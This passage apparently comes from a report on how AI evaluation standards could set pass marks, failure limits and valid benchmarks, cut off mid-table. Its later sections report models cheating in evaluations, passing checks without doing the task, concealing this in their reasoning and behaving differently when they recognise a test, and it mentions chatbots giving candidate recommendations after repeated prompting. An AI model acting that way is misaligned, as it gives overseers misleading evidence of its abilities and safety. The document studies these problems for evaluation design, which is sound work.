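Supporters reply that tests can change while the requirement stays. China's standard calls for new questions every month. MLCommons publishes 12,000 practice prompts per language and keeps another 12,000 private for the official test, so that developers cannot train on them. COMPL-AI's maintainers are replacing benchmarks that have become too easy or may have leaked into training data.

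Renewing a test keeps it difficult but can change what a score means. COMPL-AI's maintainers warn that scores from the old and new suites are not directly comparable, even on the same benchmark, partly because the new suite scores full written answers instead of the probabilities a model gives each option. MLCommons addresses this by requiring companies that quote a grade to name the language, the version and the date they retrieved it. A law that required "at least 85%" would need more than these labels, since 85% is a stricter requirement on a harder test.

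Test designers can adjust for difficulty by running a group of older models on both the old and new versions of a test. If models that averaged 85% on the old version average 75% on the new one, an old pass mark of 85% corresponds to about 75%. AILuminate's ratio adjusts automatically in a similar way, provided that harder prompts affect the reference models to the same degree. But the comparison between versions fails if the older models had trained on the old questions. Part of the drop in their scores would then be due to inflated scores on the old version, and lowering the pass mark by the full drop would make it too low. A common test can therefore last only if someone maintains it continuously and keeps its questions secret.

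### Where to set the pass mark

Even a perfectly maintained test needs a reason for its pass mark. One option is a human baseline, so that if tax advisers answer 90% of the questions correctly, a model must do the same. This is easy to explain, but the pass mark depends on which people take the test. Trainees might score 75% and specialists 97%. The mark also stays fixed while models improve, so one that was once demanding can end up allowing mistakes that most products no longer make. A model can also do more harm than an adviser with the same score, because an adviser's misunderstanding affects that adviser's clients, while a model may repeat the same mistake to every customer who asks.

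A pass mark tied to the best available model rises as the technology improves. A rule might allow up to one and a half times the best model's error rate. If the best model is wrong 16% of the time, others may be wrong up to 24% of the time, which is lenient for tax advice. If a new model cuts the best error rate to 2%, the limit falls to 3%, and a product with a steady 4% error rate fails. Such a rule may suit a buyer choosing between current products, but it is awkward as a legal minimum because a competitor's release could suddenly make a safe product unlawful. MLCommons reduces the problem by using small open models as its reference, so widely available models already meet its standard for Good.

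The third option is to set the pass mark by working backwards from the harm people will tolerate. Suppose an assistant answers 10,000 tax questions a month, one wrong answer in 20 leads to a penalty, and the regulator will accept at most 25 penalties a month. The assistant may then give 500 wrong answers, so the pass mark is 95%. Improvements in models alone do not change the pass mark, but it rises if people use the assistant more. With 20,000 questions a month, the same limit of 25 penalties requires 97.5%.

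This gives the pass mark its clearest justification, but makes a single pass mark for all models hard to defend. If accountants check the answers and only one mistake in 50 leads to a penalty, the assistant may give 1,250 wrong answers out of 10,000, so a pass mark of 87.5% is enough, even though the questions and the model are the same in both cases. The developer of a general-purpose model usually doesn't know how many people will ask about tax or how many of them will check the answer.

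## The view that standards should set failure limits for each use

The tax assistant needed 95% accuracy when customers relied on it alone but only 87.5% when accountants checked its answers, although the model and the questions were the same. Supporters of limits for each use conclude that a standard should regulate the system as it is used, rather than the model. Such a standard would allow a type of failure less often if its consequences were more serious.

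An accuracy score gives every error the same weight. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, imagine two AI agents that manage a company's files and each complete 80% of their tasks. The first sometimes puts a file in the wrong folder, which takes seconds to correct. The second has twice permanently deleted documents from a shared drive. Most companies would prefer the first agent, even if it were somewhat less accurate.

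The same researchers describe a real case in which the harm depended on the use. A customer asked Air Canada's chatbot about discounts for travel to a funeral. It told him he could claim a refund within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after the trip. He bought a full-price ticket, and the airline refused the refund because its policy did not allow one after travel. A tribunal in British Columbia held the airline responsible for what its chatbot had told him and ordered it to pay damages. A test of general knowledge would not have caught this error, which concerned one airline's rules.

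### How other industries tie failure rates to harm

Aviation regulators sort failures into classes such as minor, major, hazardous and catastrophic, and set a target probability for each. For catastrophic failures, the target is less than one in a billion per flight hour. In nuclear power, analysts model thousands of ways a reactor could fail. They estimate how likely each is and what it would cause, including radiation doses and economic damage.

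The international standard IEC 61508 sets failure limits for electronic safety systems at four safety integrity levels (SILs). Suppose a chemical tank would burst from excess pressure once every ten years without an automatic shut-off, and the operator decides to tolerate one burst in 5,000 years. The shut-off may then fail at most once in every 500 times it is needed. This limit falls in SIL 2, which covers failure rates between one in 100 and one in 1,000. SIL 1 is ten times more lenient, while SIL 3 and SIL 4 are each ten times stricter than the level below. If even SIL 4 is not enough, the operator must add other safeguards, such as a relief valve. For systems that work continuously, the standard sets limits per hour instead.

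A SIL limits only dangerous failures. If the shut-off closes when the pressure is normal, the plant loses production but nobody gets hurt. The level also applies to the whole protective function, from the pressure sensor to the valve, so a piece of software can't properly be called "SIL 2" on its own. A language model couldn't have its own level either, because the danger of its errors depends on the product that uses it.

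An invented standard for tax assistants could apply the same idea:

| Consequence of a wrong answer | Example | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nuisance | A wrong form number, which the tax website rejects | 1 in 20 answers |
| Penalty | A wrong filing deadline | 1 in 400 answers |
| Serious loss | Advice to hide income, which leads to prosecution | 1 in 100,000 answers |

The limit for penalties matches the regulator's earlier tolerance of 25 penalties in 10,000 answers. The assistant that scored 84% would exceed it. If one wrong answer in 20 leads to a penalty, an error rate of 16% produces about 80 penalties in 10,000 answers. The company could meet the limit by improving the model or sending questions about deadlines to a person. Showing that the assistant meets the strictest limit would take far more than 300 test questions.

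The comparison with industrial equipment is imperfect because software doesn't wear out. Engineers can estimate how often a valve will stick from what they know about wear, whereas software fails because of faults in its design. IEC 61508 therefore limits random hardware failures and also sets requirements for how engineers develop and check a system. Critics warn that this can become circular, with a system counting as SIL 2 because its makers followed the process for SIL 2. Language models are harder still to assess because they vary by chance from run to run and also have systematic weaknesses that nobody designed.

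### Four dimensions of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University looked for what aviation, nuclear power, car making and process control have in common, and identified four dimensions of reliability. They defined twelve metrics for these dimensions, each scored from 0 to 1, where higher is better. The table gives one measure for each dimension, with invented results.

| Dimension | Measure | Calculation | Example |
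|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency: does the system get the same result each time? | Outcome consistency | For each task, double the success rate, subtract 1 and square the result; then average over all tasks | 5 successes in 5 runs: 1; 4 in 5: 0.36; 3 in 5: 0.04; 0 in 5: 1 |
| Robustness: does performance hold when conditions change? | Prompt robustness | COMPL-AI's ratio of new to original accuracy, here for reworded instructions | A fall from 80% to 68%: 0.85 |
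| Predictability: does the system's confidence show when it will fail? | Brier score | Square the gap between stated confidence and the result (1 for success, 0 for failure), average, and subtract from 1 | Always 70% confident and right 70% of the time: 0.79 |
| Safety: how much harm do failures do? | Safety score | Multiply the share of tasks that break a rule by the average severity, and subtract from 1 | 4 tasks in 100 break a rule, 3 mildly and 1 severely: 0.98 |

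A model that fails a task every time gets the highest possible consistency score on that task, because its result is predictable. The consistency score is therefore useful only alongside accuracy.

The agent in the predictability example is well calibrated, since it reports 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time, but its confidence doesn't help identify which answers are wrong. Suppose another agent is also right 70% of the time, but reports 95% confidence when it is right and 30% when it is wrong. Its Brier score is 0.97. A company could let this agent act alone when it reports high confidence and pass the other cases to a person.

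The safety score gives a mild violation a severity of 0.25, a medium one 0.5 and a severe one 1. An agent can therefore do serious damage once in every 100 tasks and still score 0.98, the same as for seven mild violations. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall average for this reason and treat any decline in it as a separate constraint. Even so, a severe violation counts only four times as much as a mild one, whereas each SIL is ten times stricter than the one below. A standard would do better to limit each class of harm than to limit the combined score.

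The researchers do not propose universal thresholds. They argue that a programming agent should give consistent results, but that a brainstorming tool should not always produce the same ideas. They suggest that an organisation require minimum levels of consistency and safety before moving an agent from a trial to real work, and that these requirements rise as people check less of what the agent does. In the *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft*, they point out that aircraft systems must meet reliability targets for each class of consequence before entering service, and recommend a similar approach to AI. For example, an agent that is right 90% of the time may be good enough to assist a person but not to work alone.

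### Two ways to succeed 70% of the time

The comment also describes an agent that succeeds on 70% of its attempts at a task. Whether that is acceptable depends partly on how the failures are distributed across tasks. Suppose a tester has two agents attempt each of the same 100 tasks five times. The first has an independent 70% chance of success on every attempt, so its chance of succeeding on all five attempts at a given task is 0.7⁵, or about 0.17. The second always succeeds on 70 of the tasks and always fails on the other 30.

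| Result over five runs | Failures at random | Failures on fixed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds every time | About 17 tasks | 70 tasks |
| Succeeds sometimes | About 83 tasks | None |
| Fails every time | Fewer than 1 task | 30 tasks |

Both agents have an accuracy of 70%. If an office runs the same payroll task every weekday, the first agent has only a 17% chance of completing a week without errors. With the second agent, the office can find out in a trial whether payroll is among the 70 tasks the agent always gets right, and give the other 30 to staff.

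Random failures are easier to tolerate when the user can recognise success. A programmer who can test each attempt has a 99.8% chance of getting at least one working program from the first agent in five tries, but will never get one from the second agent if the task is among its 30 failures. Fixed failures can also affect the same people every time. If a benefits agency's chatbot always fails on questions about foreign pensions, migrants get all the wrong answers, and asking again does not help them.

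Outcome consistency distinguishes the two agents, but the score depends on the number of runs. The second agent scores 1. The first would average about 0.33 with five runs per task but only 0.16 with a very large number, because an agent often looks more consistent over a few runs than it is. A standard that required a score of at least, say, 0.3 would have to specify the number of runs, or a supplier could pass by testing less.

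### NIST's pilot with people and applications

NIST has piloted ways to test complete systems in realistic use. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot to which five organisations submitted seven applications. The pilot used three scenarios: discussing a television series without giving away the plot, planning meals, and planning travel. Each scenario stood in for a wider risk. For example, television spoilers represented private or dangerous information, and invented travel routes represented a model's confident false statements.

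Testing took place at three levels. In model testing, each application received a fixed set of prompts. One series began with a request for a hamburger and hot dog recipe, followed by requests to adapt it for a vegetarian, a small budget, a nut allergy and coeliac disease. In red teaming, people tried to make the application break its rules. In field testing, ordinary users asked for what they wanted and then filled in a questionnaire. Seven annotators assessed 508 of the resulting dialogues.

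An application broke a rule if it released prohibited information or withheld permitted information. Of the 267 calibrated judgements reported in NIST (2025), 49 (18%) found a violation. In a larger uncalibrated set, annotators found 185 violations and could not decide in 111 cases. The undecided cases show that people often struggle to tell whether a failure has happened, even in a scenario as simple as avoiding spoilers. Because the dialogues included deliberate attacks, the violation counts don't measure how often an ordinary user would encounter a failure.

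NIST combined the annotators' judgements and the testers' answers into a Contextual Robustness Index, where 10 is the highest risk. It published three examples, each for a different application.

| Application | Fixed prompts | Red teaming | Ordinary users | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.88 |
| Television guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 6.30 |

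In each example, the overall score equals the worst of the three levels, so a good result at one level cannot offset a bad one at another. NIST warns against comparing the applications with each other, since they did different tasks. Within each application, though, the results differed by level. The television guide looked much riskier with ordinary users than with fixed prompts, and the meal planner showed the opposite pattern, so a benchmark alone would have been misleading about both.

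Users' opinions are not a substitute for checking a model's answers. In the field tests of the meal planner, the risk score was 2.03 based on users' responses and 3.56 based on annotators' judgements. A user who doesn't know that an ingredient contains gluten may be happy with the recipe.

The pilot did not set a limit on any of these scores. NIST's *ARIA Program Overview* states that the programme is not meant for oversight or certification. According to GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*, later rounds will let agencies or industries adapt the robustness scores to the risks they are willing to accept. In September 2026, NIST published a planning manual for organisations that want to run similar evaluations.

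A month earlier, the agency had released a more general draft, AI 200-2. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) takes its name from "test, evaluation, verification and validation" and from multi-event sporting contests. An organisation chooses a set of "Events" and "Tools" based on its own objectives. These produce data on "Blocks" related to the concepts it wants to measure. For the tax assistant, an event might be a session in which self-employed people ask about their own accounts, and a block might cover mistakes that lead to penalties.

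In *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, the risk consultant Marks (2026) lists the four stages: "articulate and organize", "define and construct", "apply and measure", and "synthesize and interrogate". In the last stage, the organisation works out what the results mean for its decision. The draft supports testing each use but leaves the organisation to decide how much failure to accept.

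### Testing chatbots on how to vote

A study before the US midterm elections of November 2026 is an example of an accuracy test for a single use. Innovating for the Public Good, a nonprofit, commissioned tests of ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two AI features of Google Search. Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner (2026), in the announcement *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, describe 151,872 answers to common questions from voters in 63 election races and report significant gaps between answers in English and in Spanish.

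McQue (2026) reported on the study for the American broadcaster NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. According to a summary of the story in Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), 13.9% of the answers about voting logistics in October were wrong or out of date, and 5.9% had errors that could mislead voters. Such an error might cause somebody to miss a deadline or turn up on the wrong day. More than half of the faulty answers therefore had no error of this kind, and a failure limit for this use would focus on the rest.

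About a third of Claude's answers to voting questions were wrong or out of date, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. For example, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan congressional district that were later than the real ones. A voter who relied on them could have lost the chance to vote, while a deadline a week too early would have done much less harm.

Anthropic, which develops Claude, objected that IFPG had done part of the research through an API, the interface that programmers use to call a model directly, so some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. IFPG replied that it had compared answers from the API and the website and found them comparable. If that comparison is sound, the error rate applies to ordinary users too, but the comparison was internal. The objection is reasonable in principle, because the limit should apply to the system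 that people use. That system is the website or the app for a voter, but for a campaign group that builds its own voting assistant, it is the API and whatever the group adds. A standard could prevent this dispute by requiring testers to test the same system that the users protected by the limit use.

NPR also tested five chatbots itself by asking whom to vote for in New York races. All five refused at first. After two or three prompts, some of which said the user was in a hurry, every chatbot except Gemini offered a list of candidates. OpenAI said the experiment did not represent how most voters use ChatGPT. Anthropic said that only about 0.01% of US Claude conversations in a sample from one week in September included requests for advice on whom or what to vote for.

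These replies concern exposure, meaning how often the situation arises. Total harm depends on both exposure and the failure rate. If 0.01% of a chatbot's conversations included such a request and it answered 10% of those requests badly, a million conversations a week would produce ten bad answers, and 500 million would produce 5,000. Outsiders can measure the failure rate, but usually only the company knows the exposure, so a standard that limits total harm would have to require companies to disclose it.

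### Too many uses to list

An aircraft's flight computer has a known function, but people use general-purpose models for almost anything. No committee could set a failure limit for every use of ChatGPT, and many uses would appear after the standard was written.

Rabanser and colleagues recognise a version of this problem even for agents with narrower jobs. Engineers traditionally define reliability as the probability that a system will work without failure for a given time under given conditions. To calculate it, they must clearly define failure, the mix of demands the system will face, and the range of conditions in which it will operate. None of these is yet well defined for AI agents, which may encounter web pages, tools and instructions that nobody anticipated. The researchers therefore present their metrics as a first step towards this calculation, not a replacement for it.

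Supporters of use-based limits can reply that a standard needs to list classes of consequence rather than uses. IEC 61508 applies to all industries, and more specific standards adapt it to chemical plants, railways and cars. Under the version for cars, ISO 26262, engineers rate each hazard by its severity, how often drivers are exposed to it, and whether a driver could control it. A company with a new product can follow the same procedure. For the tax assistant, severity is the size of the penalty, exposure is how many customers ask about deadlines, and control is the chance that somebody notices a wrong answer in time. The company that builds the product can estimate all three much better than the model's developer can.

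A company also has a reason to overstate how well people check its product's answers. If it says that an accountant checks every answer, the product falls into a more lenient class, even if the accountant has only ten seconds for each answer and approves nearly all of them. A test would have to include the accountant, as field tests include users, and count the errors that reach the customer.

The reply works less well for a chatbot that its developer offers directly to the public, because nobody has chosen a use. The developer can say that the product isn't meant for medical or voting advice, but people will ask for such advice anyway. A standard could set limits for a short list of common and serious uses, whatever the developer intends, and the IFPG study shows that outsiders can test one of these uses. Uses not on the list would still need some general requirement.

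Companies that build on someone else's model control only part of the system. The tax software company can restrict its assistant to routine questions or add a human check, but it cannot retrain the model. To stay within its failure limit, it needs the developer to disclose known weaknesses and give notice before replacing the model.

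## Whether a benchmark score measures what it is said to measure

All three kinds of standard rely on test scores. A regulator who learns that an assistant answered 84% of 300 tax questions correctly wants to know how well it answers tax questions in general. The score supports a conclusion about that only if the test has construct validity, meaning that it measures the ability it is said to measure. A maths exam written in difficult English, for example, has less construct validity because it partly measures how well the candidates read English. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers needed tests for things they could not observe directly, such as personality.

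### A review of 445 benchmarks

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, examined how well language model benchmarks meet this condition. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, found 2,189 that mentioned benchmarks and language models, and narrowed these down to 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark. A team of 29 experts then answered the same questions about each paper, covering the phenomenon the benchmark was meant to measure, the task, the scoring metric and the claims drawn from the results. In the GSM8K benchmark, for example, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to solve school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right answer.

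| Finding | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Define the phenomenon they measure | 78.2% |
| Use a contested definition (among those that give one) | 47.8% |
| Use complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |
| Choose items only from data that was easy to obtain | 12.3% |
| Use uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Compare results with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Present evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |

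These figures are approximate, because reviewers often had to use judgement. When the team reviewed 46 of the papers twice, agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Choosing benchmark questions for convenience can distort results in ways that are easy to miss. Some benchmarks reuse questions from AIME, an American maths competition that bans calculators. The competition's question writers choose numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model's score on these questions does not predict how well it will handle larger numbers.

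Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations to people who build benchmarks: define the phenomenon they want to measure, measure only that, choose representative items, acknowledge the limits of reused data, prepare for contamination, use statistics to compare models, analyse the errors, and justify the benchmark's validity. They suggest publishing the completed checklist as an appendix, with a reason for every item skipped. Applying it to GSM8K, they judged that benchmark generally valid for school maths. They were more cautious about treating its scores as a measure of "logical reasoning", since the problems also test reading and arithmetic.

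A standard could easily require such an appendix, but an assessor would find it harder to judge whether its reasons are good. The review is limited in a similar way, because it covers only what authors reported about benchmarks published up to 2024, and a well-documented benchmark can still have wrong answers in its key.

### Wrong answer keys

Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *TheoPhysEval*, gave AI agents 50 unpublished calculations from theoretical physics. A typical one would take a leading specialist about a day or less. The researchers at first thought GPT-6 Astra had got several problems wrong, but when they consulted the physicists who had supplied those problems, they found subtle errors in the physicists' solutions. In each of these cases the model's answer matched the corrected solution, and its final score was 49 out of 50.

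Errors in the answer key matter more as models improve. Suppose 4 of the 100 answers in a key are wrong. A model that answers 60% of the questions correctly will be marked wrong on about 42, but only two or three of those because of errors in the key. A model that answers 98% correctly will be marked wrong on about six, four of them because of errors in the key. If the pass mark were 95%, the second model would fail despite its true accuracy of 98%.

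For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists at Yale and elsewhere reviewed answers that six physics benchmarks had marked wrong. On the three benchmarks built from public sources, they attributed only 4 of 152 failures to the model. The rest came from wrong answer keys, badly posed questions, or grading programs that rejected correct answers, in one case because the model had written the same expression in a different algebraic form. On CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 questions about the physics of materials, the physicists repaired 29 questions and dropped one. After these corrections, the score of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that preceded GPT-6 Astra, rose from 61% to 87%.

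The corrected scores may be somewhat too high. On four of the six benchmarks, the reviewers looked only at questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed on every attempt. They therefore couldn't find cases where a wrong answer matched a wrong answer key, so their corrections could only raise the score.

A standard could therefore require experts who did not write the questions to check a random sample of the answer key, including questions that models got right. The tester would report the estimated share of wrong answers in the key and rescore every model after a correction. For the tax assistant, two advisers could each solve 50 of the 300 questions without seeing the model answers.

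### Questions the model has seen before

Contamination is the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. A contaminated model can repeat memorised answers, so its score is weak evidence of how it will handle new questions. Bean and colleagues consider contamination likely even when developers act in good faith. Even without training on a benchmark, developers can gradually specialise their training methods for it by trying many and keeping those that raise the score.

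Testers have three main ways to detect contamination:

- They can search the training data for the test items. Usually only the developer can do this, and a simple search misses translations and paraphrases.
- They can put a canary string, a long random code, in the test files. A model that can complete the code has almost certainly trained on a copy. A model that can't may still have seen the questions on a page that left the code out.
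- They can write new questions of the same kind and compare the scores. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which models did significantly worse on new questions similar to those in GSM8K, and they consider contamination the likely reason.

The comparison with new questions needs a control, because the new questions may be harder. If one model scores 92% on the public questions and 80% on the new ones, while another scores 85% and 84%, the first model's drop probably comes from memorised answers. Harder questions should have lowered the second model's score by more than one point.

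A model's knowledge of a subject can look like contamination. Chandra and colleagues tested models on their physics problems with and without web search, and GPT-6 Astra solved 46 of the 50 without it. They concluded that leading models have memorised large parts of the physics literature. Physicists also use their knowledge of the literature in real work, so this is not contamination unless the literature contained the answers to the test problems. The researchers knew of no published answers at the time of the test, but some contributors had used AI tools to solve their own problems, so a leak was possible.

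A standard could require testers to report the date each set of questions first became public and to include enough new questions to show whether a model does worse on them.

### Sequestered tests and the cost of secrecy

The most thorough protection against contamination is a sequestered test, whose items the tester keeps from model developers. NIST launched a programme of such tests in July 2026, described in its *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) Overview & Road Map* (2026). Data providers volunteer an unpublished data set and a task to perform on it, and model providers volunteer their models, which NIST runs on the hidden data. NIST treats both the data and the models as controlled information, and it will publish each model's name and scores with measures of uncertainty.

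The first three tests, listed in NIST's *AITE Overview*, all ask a model to interpret images and reply in text.

| Subject | Trials | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Control of quantum dots, tiny structures that hold single electrons | 641 | Mean squared error |
| Checking of variants in the human genome | 10,000 | Average error rate |
| Recognition of public safety events | 3,000 | Detection cost, which weighs missed events against false alarms |

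None of these measures how accurately a chatbot answers questions. NIST plans to add natural language processing later, but gives no date. It launched the programme with results from a single model, listed as "Example Model 1", so models cannot yet be compared. It is accepting very few additional tests and models in the present phase, though it hopes eventually to have hundreds of tasks and data sets. The FAQ in NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* warns against expecting similar results on new data and tasks. Keeping a test hidden removes one reason to distrust its scores, but its items can still be unrepresentative.

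A tester also has to keep the questions hidden while using them. If the model runs on the developer's computers, the developer receives every question, so the tester must either run the model elsewhere or have a contract that bars the developer from keeping them.

Outsiders can't check a secret answer key for mistakes, which can be a serious problem, as with the benchmark CritPt. The company Artificial Analysis reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 32% on CritPt's 70 challenges. Ansari and colleagues had no access to the official solutions, so their physicists worked out their own. Under their procedure, the same model scored 83% on 56 of the challenges with the original wording. The difference in the sets of challenges is too small to explain a gap of about 50 percentage points. Ansari and colleagues attribute most of the gap to how the answers were evaluated. Outsiders can't determine which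 evaluation was wrong without the official key and a verdict on each challenge.

The physicists in the TheoPhysEval study could correct their errors because the researchers went back to them. A standard could give hidden tests a similar safeguard by requiring an independent expert, bound to confidentiality, to audit the answer key. Test owners could also retire part of the test each year and publish the old questions with their answers. Outsiders would then find mistakes, though late, and the remaining questions would stay secret. The case for an audit is especially strong when a test decides whether a company may sell a product, since a developer that fails because of a wrong key has no other way to prove it.

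### When every model scores near the top

The best models have saturated some very difficult tests. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems, and 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test. In December, UK AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reported that both models had broken into a new practice network, the institute's hardest to date, which it had built without any deliberate weakness.

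A very high score still supports a claim about tasks like those in the test. If every tax assistant gets 99% of routine questions right, a tax office can expect any of them to do well on similar questions. But the scores don't show which assistant is best, or how any of them would do on harder questions. Whether a test is saturated also depends on which models are tested. GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 physics problems, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, an open-weights model, solved 27.

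When models score close to 100%, errors in the answer key become the main source of differences between them. If 4 of the 100 answers in a key are wrong, a flawless model will score 96%. A score of 99% would be suspicious, because a model could reach it only by giving at least three of the key's wrong answers. The most likely explanation would be that the model had seen the key.

Tests that a computer can mark also tend to measure only part of an ability. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, recently added longer and more open-ended tasks to its tests. In the title of their report on the results, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe the relevant capabilities as "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed new evaluations of AI in one task, and METR's staff considered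 none of them useful. Chandra and colleagues make a similar point about physics. Their test begins with the calculation, which comes late in a research project, after somebody has chosen a question worth asking.

A standard could deal with saturation by requiring each report to state the highest score a flawless model could get. Once the leading models score close to that maximum, testers could still use the benchmark to check that a model meets a minimum level, but they should stop using it to rank the leading models.

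### Passing without doing the task

UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as reaching a goal through a shortcut that is outside the task or against its rules. For example, a model might look up a published solution or satisfy an automatic check without solving the underlying problem. The term does not imply that the model intends to deceive anyone. Cheating inflates a score because the shortcut would not exist, or would not help, in real work. The problem mainly concerns agents, because a model that answers questions without tools has far fewer ways to cheat.

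Cheating sometimes raises a score only slightly. NIST searched records of its agent tests in 2025 and found that OpenAI's o4-mini had passed 5 of 498 software repair tasks by satisfying the checks without repairing the software, which raised its score by about one percentage point. On most of NIST's benchmarks, successful cheating was relatively rare, although attempts were much more common.

METR (2026) found a far larger effect when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by the hours a skilled person would need. The result depended almost entirely on how METR counted the runs in which the model cheated.

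| Treatment of runs with cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tests can measure reliably |

METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement of what the model could do.

Models differ greatly in how often they cheat. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a cheating benchmark with results for 20 models. The cheating rate is the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios based on ordinary tasks. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Faisal (2026) reports rates from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google's newer Gemini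 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs, so one model's rate is weak evidence about others from the same developer.

A tester can't correct a benchmark score by subtracting the rate of cheating, because that rate depends on the circumstances. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents based on six leading models. When Vaid told agents that work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, 33% cheated in the first round. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat succeed, 94% cheated. METR likewise believes the wording of its instructions affected the rate it observed.

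Testers therefore have to look for cheating in their own results. UK AISI found attempts to cheat in every model it examined for this behaviour, at rates of 7.8% to 14.1%, according to ifeng's *最新安全评估报告* (2026). Asking the model is not enough, because when the institute asked the models about these attempts, the models described them as wrong less than half the time. The institute uses a language model to search the records and has people review transcripts before it publishes a result.

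A standard could require a written list of the resources a model may use. The tax assistant should be allowed to consult the tax authority's website, as a good adviser would, but not a page that contains the test answers. Evaluators would then review a sample of successful runs, because a run that reached the right answer by cheating would otherwise count as a success. The report would state how many runs involved cheating and give the score with those runs counted as failures, alongside any score that treats them differently.

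### Models that notice the test

Test questions often look different from real requests. They may be unusually tidy or include instructions that no customer would write. A model that notices such signs may not behave as it does with customers, and its score would then describe only its behaviour in tests. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the evaluation environment and noted "substantial situational awareness".

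When a model recognises that it is being tested, this is a greater threat to measures of caution, refusal and cheating than to measures of factual knowledge. A model that doesn't know a filing deadline can't produce it just because it has recognised a test, but it might check its work more carefully, refuse less often or follow rules more strictly. Recognising the test could also make a score too low, if the model held back on a task that it could do.

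Researchers can study the effect by sorting runs according to what the model writes about its situation. *When agents prefer hacking to failure* compares how often Claude Opus 4 cheated when it described the task as an evaluation and when it described it as real. Such a comparison can't establish the cause, because the scenarios that prompt a model to mention a test may differ in other ways. It also misses cases in which the model recognises the test but doesn't write that it has. In UK AISI's tests, models often cheated without mentioning it in their written reasoning, and they might also fail to mention recognising a test.

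A better experiment would present the same task in two forms, one that looks like a test and one that copies a real request, and assign the forms at random. Developers can also build tests from actual use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes forecasting misbehaviour by simulating deployment with traffic from the company's own programmers. A standard could require the two-form comparison for any claim about how a model behaves, but not for a simple test of facts. The tester would report the average score and the difference between the two forms.

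### Whether a score predicts performance in use

A test can avoid all these problems and still be a poor guide to real work. The strongest evidence of its value would be that systems with higher scores also make fewer mistakes for their users, which researchers call predictive validity.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Ramez Naam (2026) compared benchmark-based estimates of how long a task AI can complete with 80% success to data from OpenAI and Google on work inside the two companies. The estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The comparison is rough, because Naam had to convert one type of score into another and the companies did not measure success in the same way as the benchmarks. It is a reason to check predictions against actual use, but it does not show how inaccurate any one benchmark is.

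A proper check of the tax assistant's test score would be straightforward but expensive. The company would draw a random sample of questions that customers had asked, with personal details removed. Tax advisers would grade the answers without knowing how the assistant had scored on the test. The company would have to state beforehand what result it expected, or it could explain away any difference. If the assistant scored 84% on the test but only 70% on a large sample of customers' questions, the test questions were probably too easy or too neatly written.

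Checking several systems would also show whether the test ranks them correctly. Suppose three assistants score 94%, 90% and 84% on the test, and 85%, 80% and 75% with customers. The test ranks them correctly, so a buyer can use it to choose among them. But a pass mark of 90% would admit two assistants that are each right less than 90% of the time with customers. A regulator who wanted 90% accuracy in use would have to raise the pass mark or change the questions.

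How much evidence a standard needs therefore depends on how it uses the score. If it limits failures in one use, the test must predict errors in that use, which a company can check with its own customers. If it sets a common pass mark for every model, the test must predict errors for accountants, tax offices and members of the public alike, so checking one group would not be enough. A standard that specifies only the test method could require companies to publish how their results compare with real use and let buyers judge them. In each case the check would have to be repeated, because the model, the tax rules and users' questions all change.

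## How to count wrong answers, refusals and answers with no single key

A scoring rule turns a model's test answers into a number. It has to specify how to score a question the model gets right on some attempts and wrong on others, a reply of "I don't know", and a page of advice that is mostly correct. Two careful testers can score the same answers under different rules and report accuracies 20 percentage points apart.

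### One set of results, several scores

Suppose a tester puts 100 questions to a model five times each and gets these results:

| Right answers in five attempts | Number of questions |
|---|---|
| 5 | 40 |
| 4 | 20 |
| 2 | 15 |
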